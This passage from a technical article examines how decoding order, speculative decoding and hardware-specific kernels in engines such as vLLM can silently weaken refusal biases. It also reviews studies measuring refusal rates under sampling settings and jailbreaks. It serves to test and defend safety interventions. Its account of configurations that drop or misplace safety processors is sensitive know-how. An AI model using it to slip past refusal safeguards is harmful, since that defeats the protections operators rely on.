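$$P_{\text{replacement}}(v) \propto \max(0,\ p(v) - q(v)).$$

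Accepted drafts contribute $\min(p(v), q(v))$ to the overall probability of a token $v$, and replacements for rejected drafts contribute the remaining $p(v) - \min(p(v), q(v))$. The output therefore follows $p$, regardless of the small model's distribution $q$.

Suppose the five tokens in the example are the options at a drafted position. The small model gives "Sure" 80%, "Here" 15%, "To" 3%, and "I" and "Sorry" 1% each. The engine accepts "Sure" three quarters of the time, because the large model gives it only 60%. Overall, it accepts 80% of the drafts. The replacements for rejected drafts add 4 percentage points to "I", which brings it to the large model's 5%.

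This guarantee protects a safety intervention only if the engine includes the intervention in $p$. vLLM's code has treated different settings in different ways:

| Setting | Earlier code | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Ignored after a warning at startup | Request rejected |
| Min-p | Ignored after a warning at startup | Request rejected |
| Minimum length | Ignored after a warning at startup | Applied to drafted tokens |
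| Custom processors | Error at startup | Not applied to drafted tokens |
| Penalties | Marked as incompatible | Applied to drafted tokens |

Logit bias in earlier versions of vLLM is a documented example of an intervention that could fail unnoticed. When speculative decoding was on, vLLM loaded none of its built-in processors. It logged a single warning that min-p, logit bias and minimum length "won't currently work", but customers sending requests to the server wouldn't normally see it. In the example with top-p 0.9, ignoring a bias of 3 on "I" would have reduced the refusal rate from 54% to 0%.

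Another older vLLM function checked whether a request was compatible with speculative decoding. It flagged min-p and all three penalties but not logit bias, so a request that used only logit bias would have passed. It also flagged requests for log-probabilities. A developer who requested log-probabilities to investigate a problem may therefore have sent a request that the engine handled differently from ordinary traffic.

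It is safer to openly reject a request that sets a logit bias, as vLLM now does. Requests that set banned words or lists of allowed tokens don't need to be rejected, because the engine applies both to drafted tokens.

Standard tests of speculative decoding can pass even if the engine ignores a bias. vLLM describes its method as lossless, apart from small numerical errors. Its tests check that accepted and replacement tokens follow the intended distribution, and that greedy outputs are the same with and without speculative decoding. Tests that don't set a bias can't detect this fault. vLLM also doesn't guarantee stable log-probabilities, so small changes in logged values aren't reliable evidence of a fault either.

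The method can support sampling settings. Developers reviewing a code change by LiuXiaoxuanPKU asked whether the settings were ignored because of their implementation or because of the algorithm. One pointed out that the original research supports top-k and top-p by changing the large model's distribution before the comparison. A bias can be applied the same way.

Decoding is slower when $p$ includes the bias of 3 and top-p 0.9. The model then opens with "I" 54% of the time, as intended, but the small model still proposes "I" only 1% of the time, so the engine accepts 47% of the small model's drafts instead of 80%. Applying the same bias to the small model would bring the two distributions closer and recover some of the lost speed.

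vLLM also puts drafted tokens through a separate sequence of steps, which applies penalties before bans, whereas its ordinary sampler applies bans first. This difference in order is harmless because a penalty leaves a logit of minus infinity unchanged. The more important difference is that, of the processors that can change the greedy choice, vLLM runs only minimum length on drafted tokens.

If the engine accepts every draft, it adds one more token, called a bonus token, which goes through the ordinary sampler. A custom safety processor loaded alongside speculative decoding would therefore affect bonus tokens but not drafted ones. With three accepted drafts followed by a bonus token, it would act on only one token in four. The earlier code prevented this by refusing to start with both features on.

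### Different code for different hardware

The final steps of sampling often run in kernels, routines optimized for a particular kind of chip. On NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM normally uses the FlashInfer library for top-k and top-p. FlashInfer draws tokens and rejects any that top-k or top-p would exclude, instead of sorting the whole vocabulary. According to vLLM, the result is statistically equivalent to that of its ordinary PyTorch code, although individual outputs may differ.

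Some common debugging methods switch FlashInfer off. FlashInfer can't return probabilities after truncation, so a server that records processed log-probabilities uses the PyTorch code instead. It also doesn't support per-request random seeds, so if one request in a batch sets a seed, the whole batch uses PyTorch.

A developer who sees strange answers in production might turn on processed log-probabilities, fix the seed and find nothing wrong. If FlashInfer caused the problem, the test would miss it, because vLLM doesn't use FlashInfer with those settings. The switch between code paths is documented, but the failure is only possible, since vLLM's code contains no record of a FlashInfer fault that changes refusal rates.

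Hardware can cause the same mismatch. vLLM doesn't use FlashInfer on GPUs with 16 or fewer processing units, or where the library can't compile its code. A test on a small GPU may therefore run PyTorch while the production server runs FlashInfer. AMD and Intel GPUs have other optimized routines, with their own rules for when to fall back to PyTorch.

Comments in the same vLLM code describe two faults on ordinary processors. On PowerPC chips, the operation that finds the largest value gave incorrect results when compiled by PyTorch, so vLLM now runs it uncompiled there. On other processors, an earlier method of generating random noise skewed the draw, and vLLM replaced it with separate noise for each token. Neither comment is about safety, but both faults affected code that turns probabilities into a chosen token. If the draw is wrong, even a correct bias in the correct position can fail to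 produce the intended refusal rate.

A kernel could also change the order of truncation rules. vLLM's PyTorch code applies top-k, rescales the remaining probabilities and then applies top-p. Its code for AMD GPUs can pass both limits to one routine, a path labelled "joint" in a comment. If the routine checked both limits against the original probabilities, it could keep a different set of candidates. With top-k 4 and top-p 0.94 in the example, PyTorch removes "I", while such a joint rule would keep it, and the model would open with it 5.1% of the time. It isn't clear from the comment which rule the routine uses, so a developer would have to compare the two implementations.

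vLLM's current function for loading custom processors returns an empty list on TPUs, Google's AI chips, even if the developer has named a processor. The function gives no warning, though another part of the engine could reject the configuration earlier. A refusal processor that works on a GPU could therefore be missing on a TPU.

When NVIDIA's Dynamo framework splits a request between two workers, it activates custom processors only on the worker that writes the answer, so they can miss a first token that comes from the other. A processor could therefore work in a developer's tests on a single worker, then stop affecting the first token when the service grows and starts splitting requests.

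## What has been measured about decoding settings and safety

Researchers have measured how refusals change with temperature, truncation, batching and the choice of inference engine. But none of the studies reviewed here moved a safety intervention to another position in the decoding pipeline while holding everything else fixed. The evidence on order and safety is therefore indirect, although it shows how much noise a direct test would have to account for.

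### Temperature, top-p and top-k

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on harmful requests and found that safety fell as temperature rose. For R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1 family, the share of requests for which all five sampled answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k had no significant effect.

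Part of that drop may come from the measure, which penalizes variety. If half of all requests always get a safe answer and the other half never do, 50% of answers are safe and 50% of requests get five safe answers. If every request instead has a 50% chance of a safe answer each time, half the answers are still safe, but about 3% of requests get five safe ones. A higher temperature moves a model towards the second case, so the R1-7B figures don't show how much less safe its average answer became.

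*S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time for the Qwen and Llama 2 model families, with a fixed random seed. Safety scores fell as temperature or top-p rose from 0 to 1. As top-k rose to 100, they fell at first and then levelled off.

The two studies' results for top-p differ, probably in large part because they scored answers differently. Yuan and colleagues counted only prompts that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so the score starts at 100% and can only fall. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 prompts safely under greedy decoding, and sampling makes 10% of the safe answers harmful and 10% of the harmful ones safe. The model now answers 42 prompts safely (40 − 4 + 6), but its score by this method drops from 100% to 90%. Jiang and colleagues scored every request, so gains and losses could cancel out.

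The 2024 study compared the two extremes of top-p. One setting was 0, which is greedy decoding because it leaves only the most likely token, and the other applied no top-p truncation. Comparing two moderate values would probably show a smaller effect.

Sampling doesn't always make answers less safe on average. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, seven of the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested gave a higher share of safe answers with sampling than with greedy decoding. The comparison is rough because they sampled answers to only 60 of the 310 prompts.

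Neither study compared different orders of the decoding steps. Yuan and colleagues suggest that top-k had a limited effect partly because top-p ran after it and removed more tokens. That explanation depends on the order of the two rules, but they didn't test it by swapping them.

Forcing the start of an answer had a much larger effect than temperature. When Jiang and colleagues made R1-7B begin with an empty chain of thought, its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7% under greedy decoding. With sampling, the share of requests that got five safe answers rose from 15.0% to 96.7%. The system inserts this opening rather than having the model generate it, so no temperature or truncation setting can remove it. However, the model can no longer reason before it answers.

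### The choice of engine

Even greedy decoding can give different results in different software. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five frameworks on the same GPU at 16-bit precision. They compared the other four frameworks with plain Transformers on 33 combinations of model and metric. Under greedy decoding, scores differed significantly on 20 of the 33 combinations for Ollama (built on llama.cpp), 16 for LangChain, 10 for vLLM and none for Transformers' own pipeline wrapper.

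The order of temperature and truncation can't explain these gaps, since greedy decoding picks the most likely token in either order. Masoudian and colleagues attribute LangChain's differences to how it handles prompts, and vLLM's to small differences in arithmetic. Ollama also uses a converted copy of each model and its own prompt template.

The variance in scores between frameworks under greedy decoding was 39% of the variance under each framework's default settings. Much of the other 61% seems to come from differences in answer length. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. Allowing 256 tokens in every framework cut the variance from 0.00190 to 0.00118. Also using the same temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty made little further difference (0.00112).

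These tests covered factual knowledge and social bias, not refusals. They matched the values of the sampling settings across frameworks but not the order in which the settings were applied, so any effect of order cannot be separated from other differences between the frameworks.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested the safety of models in several engines. They used greedy decoding, ran one request at a time, and applied the chat template themselves to keep it constant. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the vulnerability of R1-7B to adversarial prompts still varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A developer could therefore change a model's safety by switching engines, even with the same weights and stated settings.

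Pape and colleagues looked for causes using mathematics and science questions, not the jailbreak test. One cause was a decoding step that Ollama applied by default, a repetition penalty of 1.1. Switching it off raised R1-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra start marker to the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.35 points.

Readers of published results often can't check for such problems. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally but provided no code, and only 36% of them named the engine they used.

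### Batching and speculative decoding

Engines usually process several requests in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Under greedy decoding, this can change the chosen token only when the top two tokens are almost tied. In the five-token example, "Sure" leads "Here" by 0.87, far more than a rounding error.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch conditions affect refusals by comparing answers to the same prompt across conditions, with the same weights and greedy decoding. In three small models, the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on ordinary knowledge questions.

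Most of the apparent safety changes were scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a larger test with 15 models, safety answers changed no more often than knowledge answers, and about two thirds of the safety changes were towards refusal.

Kadadekar then reran 55 cases whose labels had changed, using two versions of vLLM's arithmetic. The standard version reproduced 22 of the changes, while a batch-invariant version, designed to give the same result regardless of the batch, reproduced none. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the order of decoding steps could use the batch-invariant version to remove one source of noise.

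*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared a model's answers with and without speculative decoding, using the same prompts and main model. With the strict acceptance rule, 90.66% of 2,859 pairs of answers were identical. Of the 267 pairs that differed, 10 had different safety labels.

The study also tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore, defined as within 3 percentage points either way. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two, both on knowledge questions, showed no difference but did not pass because the test does not work when both scores are at the maximum. For refusals on AdvBench, the largest effect was equivalent to a change from 79% to 78%.

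Even with a drafting model trained to prefer harmful answers, all 4,006 outputs were the same as with the normal one. This is expected at a temperature of 0, because the engine accepts a drafted token only if it matches the main model's top choice. The result doesn't extend to sampling. The study also didn't add a logit bias or any similar intervention, so it couldn't have detected the fault that made earlier versions of vLLM ignore a bias during speculative decoding.

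### Why small effects need paired designs

Random seeds alone can change a safety score by more than many interventions do. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Running fewer experts saves time, and the paper asks whether it also weakens refusals. In one test, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 472 harmful requests at a temperature of 0.7, with a jailbreak that told it not to refuse. The percentages of harmful answers were:

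| Seed | All experts | Fewer experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 71.0% | +17.2 points |
| 2 | 49.6% | 66.1% | +16.5 points |
| 3 | 39.0% | 56.6% | +17.6 points |

Using fewer experts produced almost the same change within each seed. But comparing all experts under seed 1 with fewer experts under seed 3 would show a rise of only 2.8 points, while comparing all experts under seed 3 with fewer experts under seed 1 would show a rise of 32 points.

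The spread of 14.8 points between seeds is surprisingly large, since independent draws would give each percentage a standard error of at most 2.3 points. It arose because every request received the same seed, so random numbers that made compliance more likely could do so for many prompts at once. Giving each prompt its own seed and reusing that seed in every condition would avoid this problem and keep the comparison paired.

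A paired analysis counts the prompts whose outcome changed. With seed 1, running fewer experts turned 96 safe answers harmful and 15 harmful answers safe, a net increase of 81 harmful answers out of 472, or 17.2 percentage points. Potraghloo and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether such a split could plausibly occur if changes in both directions were equally likely.

Even paired comparisons contain some noise. Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified models with greedy decoding, changing only the order of the prompts. Up to 12.5% of the safety labels changed, although the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Researchers testing for an effect of one or two points would need similar reruns to show that the effect is larger than the noise.

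The same study shows why accuracy tests can't replace safety tests. Under greedy decoding, running fewer experts raised Qwen1.5-MoE's rate of harmful answers by 18.4 points, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. Of the 101 answers that became harmful, 92 differed from the original at the first token, which is also where the order of decoding steps can remove a refusal. Reversing temperature and truncation has only a small effect on accuracy at ordinary temperatures, but that is weak evidence about its effect on refusals.

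### The missing experiment

Earlier experiments each covered part of the question. Some reversed the order of temperature and truncation but measured only accuracy or quality. Others measured safety but kept the intervention at the same point in the decoding order. A direct test would need a single program that can run the same steps in any order, so that differences between inference engines don't affect the result.

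An intervention, temperature and one truncation rule can run in six orders. For a bias of 3 on "I" with top-p 0.9, the five-token example predicts these chances of opening with "I":

| Order | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias → temperature → top-p | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Bias → top-p → temperature | 70% | 54% | 44% |
| Temperature → bias → top-p | 11% | 54% | 78% |
| Temperature → top-p → bias | 0% | 0% | 74% |
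| Top-p → bias → temperature | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p → temperature → bias | 0% | 0% | 0% |

vLLM's built-in bias uses the first order, and llama.cpp uses the second by default. At a temperature of 1, it matters only whether the bias is applied before or after top-p, so the six orders reduce to two procedures. Any measured difference between equivalent orders is noise.

The experiment could test a logit bias, a ban and classifier guidance in all six orders, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. It could use top-p 0.9, min-p 0.1 and top-k 50 as the truncation rules. Top-k would provide another check because it commutes with temperature when the two steps are adjacent. A steering vector has to be applied inside the model, but the experiment could still reverse the steps that follow it. Each order would also need a run with no intervention.

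Keeping a bias at the same strength in each order would show what happens when a developer copies a setting from one engine to another. It wouldn't show whether one order is better, because temperature rescales a bias that comes before it. The researchers should therefore test a range of strengths in each order and plot harmful compliance against needless refusals. If two orders produce the same curve, a developer can compensate for the difference by adjusting the strength.

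Three outcomes matter:

- **Harmful compliance**, on plain harmful requests and on the same requests with a jailbreak. Requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would be the most informative.
- **Needless refusal**, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in the XSTest benchmark.
- **Quality**, on mathematics problems and longer writing.

The judge of harmful compliance should be a different model from the classifier that guides decoding, and people should check the answers whose labels change. In Kadadekar's review, 46 of 63 apparent changes weren't real, so automatic labels can be badly misleading when the true effect is small.

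The researchers could begin with a first stage that needs little compute and no sampling. They could save the logits for the first token of each answer and calculate the exact chance that the answer opens with a refusal under each order of decoding steps, as in the table above. This would show how often the order matters for real prompts and which settings deserve a full test, though judging safety would still require complete answers.

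The number of prompts depends on the net change that the researchers want to detect, $\delta$, and on the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction, $\psi$. For a paired test with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In a paired comparison where 10% of outcomes change, detecting a net change of 3 percentage points takes about 870 prompts, or about 1,500 after adjusting for ten main comparisons. If 5% of outcomes change, detecting a net change of 1 point takes about 3,900 prompts for a single comparison. Without pairing, detecting a 3-point change from a rate near 50% would take about 4,400 prompts in each group.

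Three interventions, six orders, three temperatures and three truncation rules make 162 conditions. With 1,500 harmful requests per condition, each model would generate 243,000 answers. Potraghloo and colleagues generated and judged 7,080 answers in 29 to 48 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, generating and judging answers to the harmful requests would take 17 to 27 hours per model. Classifier guidance would be slower, and the harmless requests, quality tests and different intervention strengths would add time.

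## What a specification of an intervention has to state

When temperature and top-p are also used, "add 3 to the logit of 'I'" can describe six procedures, one for each order of the three steps. In the five-token example, at a temperature of 0.5, the response opens with "I" between 0% and 74% of the time, depending on the order. A developer could remove the ambiguity by listing every decoding step in order, stating what the final distribution must look like, or requiring every deployment to pass a test.

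### Listing the whole pipeline

For a given set of logits, a complete list of steps and settings determines the final distribution. The difficulty is making the list complete.

FlashInfer, the sampling library that vLLM often uses on NVIDIA GPUs, has a tool for writing such a list. A developer creates a `LogitsPipe` object from a sequence of steps, such as temperature, softmax, top-p and the draw, and the library runs them in that order. It also checks that each step can accept the type of data the previous step outputs, which can be logits, probabilities or token IDs.

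The type check rules out some orders. Temperature takes and returns logits, top-p takes and returns probabilities, and softmax, which can appear only once, turns logits into probabilities. The built-in steps therefore can't reproduce llama.cpp's default order, which runs top-p before temperature. A developer would have to write a custom step that applies temperature to probabilities.

A logit bias also needs a custom step. If its author declares that it takes and returns logits, as in FlashInfer's template for custom steps, the library will reject a pipe that puts the bias after top-p, which is the most damaging mistake in the running example. But the library will accept the bias either before or after temperature, even if that order is wrong, because both steps take and return logits.

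The type check has another gap because top-k accepts either logits or probabilities. A pipe that applies top-k with k = 3 to the logits and then adds the bias passes the check, even though top-k has already removed "I".

The check also covers only the declared type, so invalid values can pass. The documentation's top-p example starts from random numbers that sum to 1, and one pair of "probabilities" is −0.25 and 1.25. The top-p step accepts them and returns 0 and 1.

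A developer can close these gaps with a custom validity check, a function that receives the list of operations and could reject any pipe that applies the bias after temperature or truncation. FlashInfer compiles the pipe by default and runs such checks when it does.

Printing a FlashInfer pipe shows both the steps the developer listed and the operations FlashInfer will run after merging some of them for speed. A log could store this output with each test result, but it would also have to include the temperature and top-p values, because the program supplies those separately each time it runs the pipe.

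### What the list can leave out

Even "top-k, then top-p" can be ambiguous, because a setting on the top-k step of a FlashInfer pipe makes it apply the two rules jointly instead of in sequence. FlashInfer's combined sampling function also lets callers choose between the two behaviors through the `filter_apply_order` argument, which defaults to applying top-k first.

The difference has a simple form. If the top $k$ tokens have a total probability of $Q$, applying top-k first means that top-p only has to collect

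$$pQ$$

of the original probability. The joint rule has to collect $p$, or all $k$ tokens if they fall short. It can therefore keep more tokens than the sequential rule, but never fewer.

A change made for speed can alter this choice. HirokenOvo (2025) proposed switching TensorRT-LLM from top-k first to the joint rule because FlashInfer's default became slow when some logits were minus infinity, as happens when a minimum length bans the end token. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a minimum length of 200 tokens, the switch cut the average time per answer from 7.1 to 4.9 seconds.

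The test used top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. If the top 20 tokens hold 90% of the probability, the sequential rule rescales them to sum to 1 before applying top-p, so it stops at 72% of the original probability. The joint rule stops at 80%. A refusal token between those two cutoffs survives only under the joint rule.

vLLM's documentation is clearer about one of its own routines. The vLLM page on a combined kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU code, specifies that top-k runs first and that top-p then uses the remaining tokens. That one sentence is enough to work out which tokens survive.

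Another FlashInfer setting, `top_k_max`, can override a user's choice of top-k. For large vocabularies, an engine can use it to cap top-k at a value of up to 256. If a request has a higher value or turns top-k off, FlashInfer uses the cap instead. When a request turns top-k off, its log would show no top-k, although the engine had removed every token ranked below the cap.

Exact reproduction also depends on the software version. FlashInfer used to apply the first random seed in a batch to every answer, even when the caller supplied a different seed for each. A later fix made it use all the seeds, so the same call can produce different text before and after the fix. The random numbers still depend on an answer's position in the batch. To reuse the same random draws with and without an intervention, a researcher therefore has to keep each prompt's seed and batch position the same.

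Some details lie outside the pipeline. A list of steps doesn't show whether "I" includes a leading space, which chat template produced the logits, or how an engine handles settings the user leaves out. Roush and colleagues call on researchers to report sampler order, but many papers don't even name the engine.

### When the software chooses the position

NVIDIA's Dynamo lets developers write one custom processor for TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang, with an accompanying specification that NVIDIA describes as "backend-neutral". The processor receives the tokens so far and the current logits, and edits the logits. These inputs don't show whether the engine has already divided the logits by the temperature, so the same code could add a bias of 3 in all three engines and have a different effect in each.

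In Hugging Face Transformers, the software also determines the position of a watermark. A watermark changes the model's choice of tokens in a pattern that a detector can later recognize. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), Google DeepMind's method requires the user to set a list of secret keys and the length of the token sequences it uses, then pass them to the function that generates text. Neither setting determines where the watermark acts relative to temperature or truncation.

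The watermark's position could affect refusals. This is easiest to see with a simpler kind of watermark, which adds a small bias to a pseudo-random set of tokens. Suppose it adds 2 to the logits of "To" and "I" in the running example, at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9. If the watermark comes after top-p, the model never opens with "I". If it comes before, the model opens with "I" 20% of the time, so a feature meant only to identify AI-written text would also act as a refusal bias.

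A watermark applied last cannot change the candidate set, but it has no effect at positions where truncation leaves a single token. Hugging Face notes a similar limit for factual answers, where watermarking can change less of the wording without introducing errors.

A fixed position is convenient if the library documents it and doesn't change it. Otherwise, users have to read the code. Raschka uses watermarking to argue that code is still worth reading, because it shows exactly where the step acts and the consequences of that position.

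### Stating the result

A developer could instead specify a property of the final distribution and leave the implementation to each engine. "This token has probability zero" is a good candidate, since temperature, penalties and finite biases can't restore a banned token.

The specification "The odds of this token rise by a factor of 20" is less clear. At a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9, truncation removes "I" when there is no bias, so its odds are zero, and multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. The developer therefore has to specify the order by stating that the factor applies before truncation.

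The factor also has a different meaning from a fixed bias. A custom processor in vLLM receives the sampling settings of each request that joins the batch, so it could read the temperature and add

$$b = T \ln 20$$

before vLLM divides by $T$. This raises the odds before truncation by a factor of 20 at every positive temperature. The bias would be about 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 6 at a temperature of 2. For greedy requests, however, $T$ is 0 and the bias disappears, so the model opens with "Sure". A fixed bias of 3 would make it open with "I".

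A third option is to specify the final probability of "I", but top-p makes some values impossible to reach with a bias. At a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9, raising a bias that comes before top-p has these effects:

| Bias on "I" | Candidates | Final probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.47 | "Sure", "Here", "To" | 0% |
| 0.47 to 3.93 | "I", "Sure", "Here" | 8.6% to 75% |
| 3.93 to 5.14 | "I", "Sure" | 81% to 93% |
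| Above 5.14 | "I" | 100% |

No value of the bias gives "I" a probability of 5%, 78% or 95%. An engine could reach those figures by setting the probability of "I" after truncation and rescaling the other candidates, but that would be a different intervention.

A minimum probability is easier to meet than an exact one. In this example, any bias of at least 2.84 gives "I" a final probability of at least 50%. But the required bias depends on the prompt, so the engine would have to calculate it for each request. It would also have to identify harmful requests first, or it would force the same share of refusals on harmless ones.

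Specifying the exact probability of one token does not determine the probabilities of the others. In the running example, banning "Sure" either before or after top-p 0.9 sets its probability to zero, but a refusal is possible only if the ban comes before top-p. If the developer cares about refusals, the target has to include their probability too.

Specifying a target for the whole candidate set can avoid some of these problems. *logits-processor*, by phanerozoic, offers a sampling function that keeps the intersection of the top-k, top-p and min-p sets. If a program computes all three sets from the same probabilities, the order in which it computes them does not matter. With top-k 4 and top-p 0.94, the intersection keeps "I", which sequential rules can remove if top-k runs first. The specification still has to state whether the probabilities are taken before or after temperature is applied.

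This approach can be extended to give a formula for the entire final distribution. An ordered list of steps is one way to write that formula, and different lists can give the same one. For example, adding 3 to a logit before dividing by the temperature $T$ is the same as adding $3/T$ afterwards. A specification therefore has to determine the formula, but an engine can run any equivalent list of steps.

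### Requiring a test

A behavioural test can catch faults that a written specification misses, such as an ignored setting or the wrong token ID, but it covers only the prompts and settings tested.

Testing a bias of 3 with top-p 0.9 at a temperature of 1, though a natural choice, won't reveal whether the bias is mistakenly applied after temperature. The mistake affects the output only when a user changes the temperature.

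The choice of prompt matters just as much. Suppose the model already gives "I" a probability of 95% for a clearly harmful request. At a temperature of 1, top-p 0.9 leaves "I" as the only candidate, so every answer opens with it under all six orders, even without the bias. A test made up only of requests that the model reliably refuses would therefore pass even if the order were wrong or the bias were missing.

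Where the software allows it, calculating the probabilities is more sensitive than counting openings. Transformers can return the model's prediction scores with the generated text, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*. In vLLM, processed log-probabilities serve the same purpose, but requesting them turns off the FlashInfer code, so the developer also needs to count openings on the code that customers will use.

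A developer can limit use to the tested settings. In vLLM, a custom processor can include a `validate_params` function, which checks a request's sampling parameters and refuses the request if they are invalid. It could reject a temperature of 3 if the tests stopped at 2. This prevents customers from going far outside the tested range, but it doesn't prove that every value between two tested temperatures is safe.

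### When the order is unnecessary

For some interventions, the specification needs to state only part of the order, or none of it. If at least one permitted token always remains and the developer cares only that a banned token never appears, the ban's position can be left out. The easiest way to make sure truncation leaves a permitted token is to apply the ban first. If there might be no permitted token left, the specification needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal, because some engines can then output a banned token.

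A specification also doesn't need to state a logit bias's position if the temperature is 1 and the pipeline has no truncation or repetition penalty. At other temperatures, it can still list logit biases, presence penalties and guidance scores as a group and state only that the group comes before temperature, provided that the numbers they add or subtract don't depend on the current logits. The order of these edits within the group then doesn't affect the result. A repetition penalty can't be in the group because it multiplies or divides.

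If a deployment uses greedy decoding for every request, the specification needs to state only that the engine applies the bias before any truncation and before choosing the top token.

### A sample specification

A specification for the refusal bias can combine a formula, a list of the surrounding conditions and a test:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model | These exact weights, with this tokenizer and chat template |
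| Token | The token ID of "I" without a leading space, only at the first position of the answer |
| Starting point | The model's logits after any steering, with no earlier decoding steps |
| Order | Add 3 → divide by temperature → top-p 0.9 → draw |
| Temperature | 0.5 to 2, or 0 for greedy decoding; reject other values |
| Other steps at this position | No penalties, bans, required format, top-k, min-p or hidden limits |
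| Software | The engine and sampling-library versions, with speculative decoding off |

For sampled requests, the engine must first calculate

$$q_v = \frac{e^{(z_v + b_v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{(z_u + b_u)/T}},$$

where $b_v$ is 3 for "I" and 0 for every other token. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose $q$ values total at least 0.9, rescales those values to sum to 1, and draws from them. For greedy requests, it chooses the token with the highest $z_v + b_v$.

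In vLLM, a custom processor can add the bias at the first position if the developer doesn't label it argmax-invariant. The built-in logit bias wouldn't meet this specification because it stays on for the whole answer. In llama.cpp, the user would have to move temperature ahead of top-p and leave out the other samplers. A FlashInfer pipe could express the order directly, but only for sampled requests, because its temperature has to be positive.

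Two sets of samples can detect a misplaced step. The first uses the bias at a temperature of 0.5, and the second uses no bias at a temperature of 2. Both use top-p 0.9. In the running example, these are the chances of opening with "I":

| Order | Bias of 3, T = 0.5 | No bias, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias → temperature → top-p (specified) | 74% | 13% |
| Bias → top-p → temperature | 70% | 0% |
| Temperature → bias → top-p | 11% | 13% |
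| Temperature → top-p → bias | 0% | 13% |
| Top-p before both other steps | 0% | 0% |

For the first set, the developer draws 30 answers and requires at least 12 to open with "I". An engine that uses the specified order would fail by chance less than once in 30,000 tests, and one that adds the bias after temperature would pass just as rarely. This set can't reliably distinguish the first two rows, whose rates are 74% and 70%.

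The second set of tests can detect a wrong order. The developer draws 80 answers and requires at least one to open with "I". An engine that follows the specified order would fail this test about once in 45,000 runs, while one that runs top-p before temperature would always fail. The answer to a single greedy request with the bias should also open with "I". If it opens with "Sure", the engine may be adding the bias after making the greedy choice.

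For a real model, the developer would save the first-token logits for several prompts, calculate the same table for each, and choose prompts for which the orders give very different results. The pass marks would depend on the predictions for those prompts. The samples should come from the production server, without fixed seeds or processed log-probabilities. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model, engine or sampling library changes.
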